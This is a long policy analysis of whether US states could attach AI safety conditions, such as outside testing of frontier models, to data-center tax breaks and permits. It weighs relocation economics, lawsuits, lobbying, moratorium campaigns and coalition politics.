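Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, called them "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they claim to restrain. He argues that large AI developers can spread the fixed cost of compliance over one family of models, while businesses that make many small custom models cannot. Londono (2026) favors light regulation in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a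 Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, and notes that any bill must survive a presidential veto. Mike Johnson, the Republican House speaker, said in September that companies were responsible for making AI safe. Saunders (2026) reports in *Mike Johnson Told the AI Companies to Regulate Themselves* that House leaders had scheduled a vote that same week on who pays for data centers' power.

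A company that publicly supports regulation may still oppose a particular rule. Elon Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September while his company xAI was suing California over a much milder law on training data. A company can also sincerely want a rule for the whole industry but refuse one that slows only itself. Safety conditions on a single campus have this problem because a rival can train its next model somewhere else.

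### Moving to another state

Companies often say they will build elsewhere if a state withholds a tax break. In *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (2018), the economist Timothy Bartik reviewed 30 studies that tried to estimate how often this is true. Some surveyed companies, and others compared companies or places with and without incentives. Bartik concluded that a typical incentive changes the decisions of 2% to 25% of the companies that receive it. He thought many of the studies overstated the effect.

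In *State Taxation and the Reallocation of Business Activity*, Xavier Giroud and Joshua Rauh (2019) studied taxes instead of incentives, using Census records to follow companies with sites in several states as tax rates changed. If a state raised its corporate tax rate by a tenth, say from 6% to 6.6%, companies that paid the tax had about 4% to 5% fewer sites and workers there. About half of the lost activity moved to other states.

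JLARC reached a very different conclusion about data centers in Virginia, estimating in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using the state's sales-tax exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. That estimate is hard to check, since many other states offered similar exemptions by then, but data centers are probably more sensitive to taxes than most businesses. They need few local workers and can serve distant customers, and the exemption applies to their largest expense.

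JLARC made its estimate when power was easier to get. Taxes matter less to a company that has found only one site with electricity than to one choosing among several. So the share of data-center investment that would leave today over the loss of a tax break is probably well below 90%, though it could still be above Bartik's range. Economists will eventually get better evidence from the states that withdrew their exemptions in 2026.

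A company that dislikes the condition can move, or it can stay and pay the sales tax. It will accept the condition only if both alternatives cost more than complying. By the earlier estimates for a one-gigawatt campus, paying the tax on the first set of servers would cost about $1.76 billion, and each month of delay from moving would cost about $500 million.

| Best site in another state | Cost of moving there | Most the condition can cost before the company avoids it |
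|---|---|---|
| Same exemption, power at the same time | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Same exemption, power two months later | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Same exemption, power six months later | $3 billion | $1.76 billion |
| No exemption, power at the same time | $1.76 billion | $1.76 billion |

In the third row, the company would rather stay and pay the tax than wait six months. The table leaves out land prices and network connections, and delay would cost less for a company that had not yet bought its servers. Still, the table shows why a state acting alone has limited leverage. If Ohio reopened its exemption without a safety condition and could supply power just as soon, Virginia could require almost nothing of companies.

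Several states acting together could remove a company's best alternatives. If Virginia, Ohio, Georgia and Texas all adopted the same condition, a company might have to wait six months for power somewhere else, and each of the four could then impose a condition costing up to $1.76 billion. But a fifth state would benefit from staying out, because it could attract the campuses that the others had made more expensive.

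States have had trouble keeping such agreements. In 2019, Missouri and Kansas stopped using tax incentives to lure jobs from each other within the Kansas City area. Five years later, Kansas legislators approved a plan to help pay for stadiums that might attract two professional sports teams from the Missouri side. A legislature worried about acting alone could make its safety condition take effect only once enough other states adopt it. The National Popular Vote compact, which would change how states award their electoral votes, works this way, but after nearly two decades it has not taken effect because too few states have joined.

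Political opposition to data centers may limit where companies can build, even without any agreement about AI. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Parekh reported that candidates who promised tougher data-center rules won governorships in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia. As more places refuse data centers, a site with electric power and a willing government becomes more valuable, even if that government wants a safety commitment.

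Model training, the work that most concerns safety advocates, is also the easiest to move. A company may want to answer users' requests from a nearby data center to avoid delays, but it can train a model almost anywhere with enough chips and electricity. A strict condition might therefore drive training elsewhere while the data centers that serve users stayed in the state. If the condition applied only to the grid connection, a company could also avoid it without leaving by generating its own power.

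### The lawsuit over Saline Township

The Michigan campus shows how quickly a builder can use a lawsuit to reverse a local decision. On September 10, 2025, the Saline Township board voted 4–1 against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for the project. Related Digital and the landowners sued two days later. They accused the township of exclusionary zoning (unfairly limiting what owners can do with their land), according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*.

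The board soon gave in. The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response* reported that the board approved a settlement after more than two hours in closed session with its lawyers and the planning commission. Only the township supervisor, Jim Marion, was opposed. On October 15, 33 days after the builder sued, the two sides filed a consent judgment, which is a settlement that a court can enforce. No court had decided whether the original rejection was legal.

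In return, the township of 2,277 people received several site conditions, including $8 million for fire services, $4 million to preserve farmland and $2 million for a community fund, according to Planet Detroit (2025). These payments total $14 million, or 0.2% of the project's reported cost of $7 billion at the time. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that either side brought up the safety of OpenAI's models.

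Kathryn Haushalter, who lives 256 yards from the site, tried to undo the settlement, arguing that the board had not voted on it in public. The township's attorney and clerk replied that the vote was public and that a clerical error made it look secret, according to Planet Detroit (2025). Haushalter's lawyer also argued that the settlement created a form of conditional zoning that the township's own ordinance barred. Planet Detroit later reported that a judge refused to let her join the case. Other residents joined her in a separate complaint.

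Construction went ahead. The companies said in April 2026 that they had secured financing and major work was well underway, though Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, was still challenging the site's heavily redacted power contracts. By June the reported cost had reached $16 billion, and the builders planned to use about 700 union workers under a labor agreement, according to *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (Obando, 2026).

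The township got another chance to bargain in July, when it received a request for a $147 million local tax break for the project, more than ten times the settlement payment. Bridge Michigan's *Massive data center wins local tax break* (2026) reported that the board approved about one-ninth of that amount. The board could refuse most of the tax break without stopping a project already under construction, so it had little reason to fear another zoning lawsuit. This is some evidence that a small government can hold firm more easily on a subsidy than on a rezoning.

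The Saline case is a reason not to rely on local permits, but it is weaker evidence of whether companies would sue over a safety condition. The board had refused the project outright, so the builder had little to lose by suing. A builder that received a permit with a safety condition could start work and leave any lawsuit to its tenant.

The tenant might prefer to have a trade association sue, because an AI developer that had publicly asked for mandatory testing would look foolish challenging a state that required it. NetChoice, for example, whose members include Google and Meta, brought the case that blocked California's requirement for reports on risks to children.

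### Lobbying and elections

Companies that lose in a legislature can try to elect different legislators. OpenAI, Anthropic and a few wealthy executives and investors gave more than $180 million to AI industry political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of the money went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates.

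The industry funded opposing sides. Leading the Future, whose largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave $1 million to Public First's network. Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

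The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a supporter of state AI regulation who coauthored New York's RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Stan reported that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The attacks on Bores might frighten a state legislator who is considering sponsoring a safety condition, but the voters did not choose an opponent of regulation.

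AI-funded super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, according to a tracker that Stan cites. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", then lost despite $4.8 million in spending by Leading the Future's allies, their most in any such race. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

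Lobbying against a safety condition could still succeed despite that record. The $79 million was less than 5% of the value of one large campus's sales-tax exemption, so companies could afford to spend far more. Lobbying on a tax bill also attracts less attention than a Senate campaign. State legislators would write most safety conditions, and Chenoweth (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that super PACs on both sides were active in state elections too.

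Lobbyists who want Congress to override state conditions will face a less friendly majority when Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three main frontier AI bills in early December would override stronger state laws. Companies that dislike a condition may therefore lobby the state that adopted it harder.

### The industry's best objections

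A company could support mandatory safety testing and still oppose separate rules in each state. It may train one model across campuses in several states and run it in many more. One state might require a public test report while another requires the company to keep the same details secret. Even without a direct conflict, the strictest large state would in effect set policy for the whole country, and voters elsewhere would have no say. States could avoid most of these problems by adopting the same definitions and accepting one another's test reports. They would then have to agree on who may run the tests, or companies would look for the most lenient evaluator.

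Delay could also make people less safe in some cases. A new model might find flaws in hospital software before criminals did, and holding it back for a month would leave those flaws open. A condition in one state could also give an advantage to a less careful competitor somewhere else. Amodei's proposal includes a waiting period, so at least one AI developer considers some delay worthwhile, but his rule would apply to the whole industry. A state can reduce the harm from delay by setting a deadline for the evaluator and allowing emergency use under supervision. It should not let every model proceed automatically when the deadline passes, because a shortage of evaluators would then let models through without proper testing.

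Few state governments are ready to supervise frontier models. New York is still staffing its AI oversight office, and Texas had audited only a small share of the data centers in its tax program by July. An inexperienced agency could approve a dangerous model and give the public false confidence. It would also collect reports on how a model might help someone build a weapon, which would make it a target for hackers. These risks are a good reason for a state to rely on approved outside evaluators and receive only their conclusions, with the sensitive details stored somewhere more secure. They are a weaker argument against having any condition, because the companies have already agreed to outside auditors.

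Builders have the strongest complaint. A builder borrows heavily and repays the loan from rent. If a city could revoke the builder's permit because a tenant skipped a test seven years later, the lender would have to price a risk that neither it nor the builder could observe. A tenant with valuable secrets would never let the builder inspect its code. Some lenders would refuse to lend, even for projects whose tenants would never train a frontier model.

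Having the AI developer sign for its own conduct answers most of this complaint, but the model clause still requires the operator to exclude any frontier AI developer that has not signed. If a cloud company rents the building, the operator may not know who the cloud company's customers are. The clause should therefore let the operator rely on a written statement from the cloud company, and penalize the operator only if it knew the statement was false or ignored clear signs that it was.

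## Would conditions serve AI safety better than opposing construction?

Some of the strongest objections to safety conditions come from people who want tougher rules for AI companies. Many opponents of construction think a deal with a builder would give away their only bargaining power. Other critics would leave data centers alone and regulate the models directly.

### Blocking, bargaining and regulating directly

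Some opponents of construction hope that a shortage of computing capacity will slow the development of more capable models. Others want to pressure Congress. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight*, from April 2026, takes the second approach and calls a moratorium "the only leverage we have" to bring AI under democratic control.

The organizer Astra Taylor and the environmental advocate Saul Levin made a similar case in The Guardian in May. They were replying to Holly Buck, a University at Buffalo professor who wants to regulate AI as a public utility and considers a moratorium a blunder for the left. In the Democracy Now! interview *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*, Taylor said she liked the idea of democratic governance but that people need leverage to get it. Data centers give people a place to organize locally and a way to block something the industry needs. Taylor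 hopes the pressure will help Democrats propose "smart regulations", along with measures such as a jobs guarantee.

Even if a moratorium never passes, the threat of one might also lead an AI developer that dislikes mandatory testing to accept it to avoid a ban on new data centers. In March, Brad Carson, who runs the AI-safeguards group Public First Action, warned that the White House was taking a risk by relying on very limited regulation. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that "plan B is Bernie" if that approach failed.

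People who prefer conditions assume that most data centers will be built somewhere, and they want a commitment in return for approval. IFP's plan to trade faster permits for stronger security is the most detailed version. On local harms, Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) similarly argues that slower construction will not end the demand for computing power, so communities that allow projects should get safeguards and public information. For AI safety, the attraction of a condition is that a company can earn approval by changing its conduct, whereas under the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez moratorium it could only wait for Congress to act.

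Supporters of direct regulation think advocates should focus on the models themselves. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge describes the moratorium as an attempted "double-bank shot" that would regulate buildings to limit computing, and limit computing to pause AI's progress. Purser suggests that Congress instead tighten controls on chip exports, protect whistleblowers and fund a federal institute with the power to require evaluations of frontier models.

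Some advocates who fear human extinction also reject the moratorium. They expect AI developers would keep training models in existing data centers and use the delay to secure power for new ones, while China carried on. They want a treaty that prohibits building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and provides for international monitoring of the computing in large data centers. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* shows that some groups want to stop frontier AI worldwide, not just data-center construction.

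Direct regulation has a mixed record. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits advocates who worked inside governments with helping to shape the European Union's AI Act and with results such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the UK's AI Security Institute. President Trump revoked Biden's order as soon as he returned to office. The California and New York laws have survived so far, but they leave most decisions about testing to the companies.

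### The threat to refuse and the power to approve

A government can bargain only if it can refuse a project when the company rejects its terms and approve it when the company accepts them. The November elections made refusal more believable. Across the local ballot measures, 77% of voters rejected data centers (Mahoney 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). The newly elected governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas had promised moratoriums (Mansoor 2026, *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*). Democrats also won control of Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates electric utilities, for the first time since 1996.

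Two large states had acted before the elections. In July, New York began a pause of up to a year on state environmental permits for data centers that use at least 50 megawatts. In August, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who had strongly supported data centers, began a temporary moratorium, according to Wired's *Candidates Are Signing a Pact Promising Action on Data Centers* (2026).

A ban can also leave local officials unable to bargain. Ten Ohio cities and villages amended their charters in November to restrict or ban large data centers, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). A city council generally can't set aside its charter because a company has offered to test its models, so it would have to ask the voters again. Other local governments have too little power to refuse a data center. West Virginia reduced local power over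 data centers in 2025, though New Hampshire legislators defeated a similar bill this May, according to Fortune (2026).

| Government | Can it refuse a project? | Can it trade approval for a safety commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio city with a charter ban | Yes | Probably only after another public vote |
| West Virginia county | With difficulty, under the 2025 law | It has little to trade |
| New York State | Yes, while its permit pause lasts | Environmental permits are a poor fit, but the legislature could use other approvals |
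| Texas | Yes, if the new governor and legislature agree | Yes, by rewriting the sales-tax exemption |

The threat to refuse may be weakest against the projects that matter most for AI safety. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders note that opponents have done best against speculative projects that might have failed anyway, while well-funded ones, such as the campus in Saline Township, have usually survived. The writer Andy Masley, who worries about advanced AI but disputes many complaints about data centers, estimates that frontier training happens at only about a dozen campuses, and he knows of no successful effort to block one.

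A state tax exemption avoids part of this problem, because a legislature can withhold it even from a campus that nobody can stop. But a campaign promise to pause construction is weak evidence that a governor would use the pause to negotiate over AI models. Ruddock also points out that few statewide races are decided by a single issue, so the November winners may not feel obliged to make data centers a priority.

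### Where the computing goes

Companies can respond to a local ban by building elsewhere, which seriously weakens local bans as a way to slow AI. Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about five to ten hours, even if companies built none of the blocked capacity elsewhere. Multiplying that by 50 states gives 10 to 21 days. Another critic of the Sanders bill guessed that a one-year national freeze might delay AI developers by a few months. Nobody has measured these effects, and the guesses differ widely, but both suggest that scattered local bans do little to slow frontier models.

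Purser cites Singapore, which paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to nearby Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. These commitments are consistent with construction moving elsewhere, but demand was growing across the region and the companies might have built there anyway. A national moratorium with strict export controls would be harder to avoid. Masley considers such a moratorium the main way he could be wrong about whether the backlash helps safety.

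Relocation is less of a problem for the argument that local fights create political pressure. If companies find those fights costly enough, they may ask Congress for national rules, even if they eventually build every rejected project in another county. But so far the pressure has led to federal action mainly on power costs. Companies signed the White House pledge to pay for their electricity, and the Ratepayer Protection Act advanced in the House. Politicians seem to be responding to the complaint they hear most, so safety advocates have little reason to assume that a general backlash will lead to rules on model testing.

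A safety condition in a single state loses its effect if the company leaves. Direct regulation can reach further. New York's RAISE Act, for example, covers models that a company offers in New York, wherever it trained them. To escape the law, a company would have to give up its New York customers, which is much harder than moving a data center. But the law would not cover a model that a company trained elsewhere and used only in its own offices there.

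Moving data centers can also make AI harder to supervise. Masley argues that regulators are fortunate that frontier models now need a few enormous campuses, because those are easy to find. If bans or strict conditions pushed companies to divide training among many smaller sites, state inspectors and the monitors of a future treaty would have more trouble finding the training.

### What a condition adds to existing law

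If Texas only required tenants of tax-exempt data centers to follow the safety frameworks they already publish for California, it would raise the penalty for violating those frameworks but add no new tests.

Texas could require more by making outside tests a condition of the tax exemption. But a legislature willing to do that could instead pass an ordinary law covering every frontier model offered in Texas. The condition would cover only models that a company trained or ran at tax-exempt sites.

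A tax condition has some practical advantages. Texas legislators are likely to debate their exemption in 2027 anyway, so advocates could try to add the condition to an existing bill. Some legal challenges would also be harder, because a company would have agreed to the condition in return for money. These are good reasons to use a tax condition as a backup if a testing law fails, but weaker reasons to prefer it when a legislature is willing to pass the law.

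New York regulators can already make rules under the RAISE Act, so a condition that repeated those rules would add only a penalty and another form to check. The same would be true of most state conditions if Congress required independent testing nationwide.

### What residents would get from the bargain

Most residents who fight data centers have no obvious reason to drop their opposition in exchange for a safety commitment. Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centers "almost every time" he knocked on doors. Masley describes a poll by Heatmap, a climate news site, in which opponents of data centers explained their views in their own words. Very few mentioned anything close to the dangers that AI safety advocates worry about. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk came last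 among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

Also, no single organization could accept a bargain on behalf of the opponents. Spotlight PA (2026) counted more than 800 groups in 49 states fighting about 1,500 planned data centers, often for different reasons. Allied national groups have their own long lists of demands. In *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI*, AI Now Institute asks for living wages, health insurance and childcare for workers, among other things. An AI developer might agree to outside testing and then cite that concession as a reason not to pay for childcare.

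Some opponents do seem to be thinking about AI itself. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, told Mansoor that blocking these buildings gives Americans a tangible way to fight back against the power of technology companies. David Karpf writes in *Data Center Activism as a Strategic Lever Against AI Expansion* that energy use would not be among his ten biggest worries about AI, but he supports the local fights as "an imperfect vessel" for a wider backlash.

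These opponents might listen to an argument about dangerous models, but many want less AI in schools and workplaces, even if it is certified as safe. Taylor, for example, objects to the technology taking over "every facet of our existence". A company could pass every safety test for biological weapons risk and still build the products she opposes.

Residents would probably tolerate a safety condition added to terms on noise and electric bills but reject one that replaced those terms. These are guesses, but a pollster could test them by describing the same data center to two groups and telling only one that outside experts would test the tenant's models. Advocates would be wise to pay for such a poll before announcing a coalition.

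A state tax exemption does not need the neighbors' consent, but many of the same people want it abolished. Senator-elect James Talarico of Texas has called for ending his state's exemption.

### The AI Pact and the two parties

In 2026, candidates tried to combine data-center rules and AI safety through a campaign pledge called the AI Pact. Its founders, who also run an anti-corruption pledge, consulted AI safety groups and other political organizations. Its five promises include support for mandatory safety reviews of AI models, an "AI dividend" for workers, and the right of consumers and companies to sue over harm that models cause. Candidates also promise to support policies against tax breaks, secret deals and excessive energy use for data centers.

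More than 15 candidates had signed the pact by late August, according to Wired. One was Gina Hinojosa, who has since won the Texas governor's race. The pact does not call for a moratorium, partly because its founders wanted candidates with close ties to labor to be able to sign. Several unions support data-center construction for the jobs it creates.

The pact improves the prospects for direct regulation, since the next governor of Texas, the state with the most data centers under construction, has endorsed mandatory safety reviews. But it makes a tax condition less likely. If Hinojosa keeps her promise to oppose data-center tax breaks, Texas could lose the approval best suited to a safety condition. Advocates would then have to ask for a testing law or find another benefit that companies want and a signer of the pact could support.

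The pact also shows a partisan gap. Its early signers were all Democrats except Dan Osborn, an independent running for the Senate in Nebraska. A progressive political action committee paid for the effort, though the founders said Republicans were welcome.

Opposition to data centers has been less partisan than support for the pact. Tom Tiffany, the Republican nominee for governor of Wisconsin, ran ads calling his Democratic opponent "data center David Crowley". Chuck Gray won a Republican House primary in Wyoming after calling for a federal ban, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). Nancy Mace, a Republican member of Congress, supported a moratorium in South Carolina.

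But national advocates and their critics are starting to present the issue as partisan. Taylor told The New Republic that the opposition was a huge opportunity for liberals and Democrats. City Journal, a conservative magazine, has emphasized her left-wing politics when criticizing the movement. One critic of the Sanders bill fears that officials such as David Sacks will dismiss all AI regulation as left-wing environmentalism. Purser considers that possible but also thinks the bill could push Republicans to develop their own AI policies. There is not enough evidence yet to say which effect is stronger.

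A call for AI safety can attract support from left and right without mentioning data centers. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping people in charge of AI, has endorsements from the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America, the AFL-CIO's technology institute and Pause AI. Signing a declaration requires little of an organization, so these groups might still disagree about a tax bill.

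A safety condition could appeal to both parties because it allows construction, which many Republicans and unions want, and requires something from companies in return. It could also annoy both, since progressives may see it as a subsidy and conservatives as regulation.

### How a condition could backfire

A weak condition could make a bad project easier to approve. Suppose a county board wants the tax revenue from a campus but faces angry residents. If the tenant promises to "develop AI responsibly", board members can say they have dealt with the dangers of AI, and the company can repeat this in its advertising. The residents lose one of their arguments, even though the company tests its models as before.

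The same promise could weaken support for real regulation. Masley worries that a politician who backs a moratorium will get credit for doing something about AI, which would reduce public interest in a bill on frontier models. A symbolic safety condition might reduce that interest even more, because it would have "AI safety" in its title and a legislator could cite it as a reason to vote against a second bill.

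Advocates also have limited time. One suggested asking a friendly county commissioner to add a clause to a data-center ban that would stop companies from offering untested AI models in the county. The advocate expected the state to object, but wanted people to think about what an untested model is. Spending an afternoon on the clause might be worthwhile as publicity, but a lawyer's time would be better spent helping to write one of the frontier AI bills that sponsors will reintroduce in Congress in January.

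Schneier and Sanders make a related criticism of the whole data-center fight. They argue that AI companies would rather debate how fast they build than how people should use their products. Their priority is corporate power, and they regard much of the talk about AI safety as marketing, so they would be unlikely to see a safety condition as the solution. Still, their warning applies to advocates who focus so much on permits that they neglect the models.

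Tax conditions could also turn safety advocates into defenders of a subsidy. If a state's main control over frontier models depended on a tax exemption, efforts to repeal the exemption would threaten the control too. A safety group might end up lobbying alongside data-center companies, against the residents and budget watchdogs it had hoped to recruit.

That could split an already uneasy coalition. Alex McCoy, of the political advocacy group Humans First, thinks AI safety advocates will never match the industry's money unless they join with people who care about jobs, children and data centers. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that such a movement would become an "omnicause" and drop extinction risk when legislators wrote the final bill. A safety group that endorsed a data center over its neighbors' objections would make McCoy's alliance much harder to build. If the group called for a ban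 instead, it could lose the support of construction unions.

Nobody can yet say how often these things would happen, because no government is known to have adopted a safety condition. Job subsidy agreements provide some evidence that officials accept weak promises and later soften them. The effects on coalitions and on later AI laws are conjecture, but plausible enough that advocates should refuse to endorse a project in return for a general pledge.

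### What even a weak condition could accomplish

A modest condition could be useful if it produced information. Even without testing, the disclosure rules advocates have proposed for grid connections would give a state a list of frontier training sites, along with signed statements it could compare with power records or an employee's complaint.

Such a list could also help advocates of an international agreement. Their plan depends on monitoring large data centers, and a country cannot offer its frontier training sites for inspection until it knows where they are. State records would give federal officials a starting point for locating those sites, although the records would be incomplete, especially for companies that avoided the condition, and some details would have to stay confidential.

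A condition could also become a model for federal law. Massachusetts passed a law in 2006 requiring most residents to have health insurance, and Congress drew on its system for the Affordable Care Act four years later. By then, people could study the program's costs and enrollment. A state that required outside testing could similarly give Congress evidence that general promises would not produce, such as how long the tests took, what they cost and how many models failed.

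Even a proposal that fails may introduce people to arguments about AI risk. A reader who replied to Purser's article defended the Sanders bill because it brings those arguments to people worried about jobs and the environment. The reader compared this to the movement for more housing, in which socialists and libertarians want many of the same zoning changes for different reasons. It is unknown whether a clause about AI testing would have the same effect, but legislators considering one would at least have to ask who would use the building and for what.

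New York has a good opportunity to try the disclosure version. While the state's permit pause lasts, its environmental agency has to identify policies to address concerns about data centers. When permits resume, the agency could ask applicants, on the application form, for the RAISE Act registration of any frontier AI developer that has agreed to rent the site. The state would then learn which data centers these companies use, without the agency having to judge any AI models.
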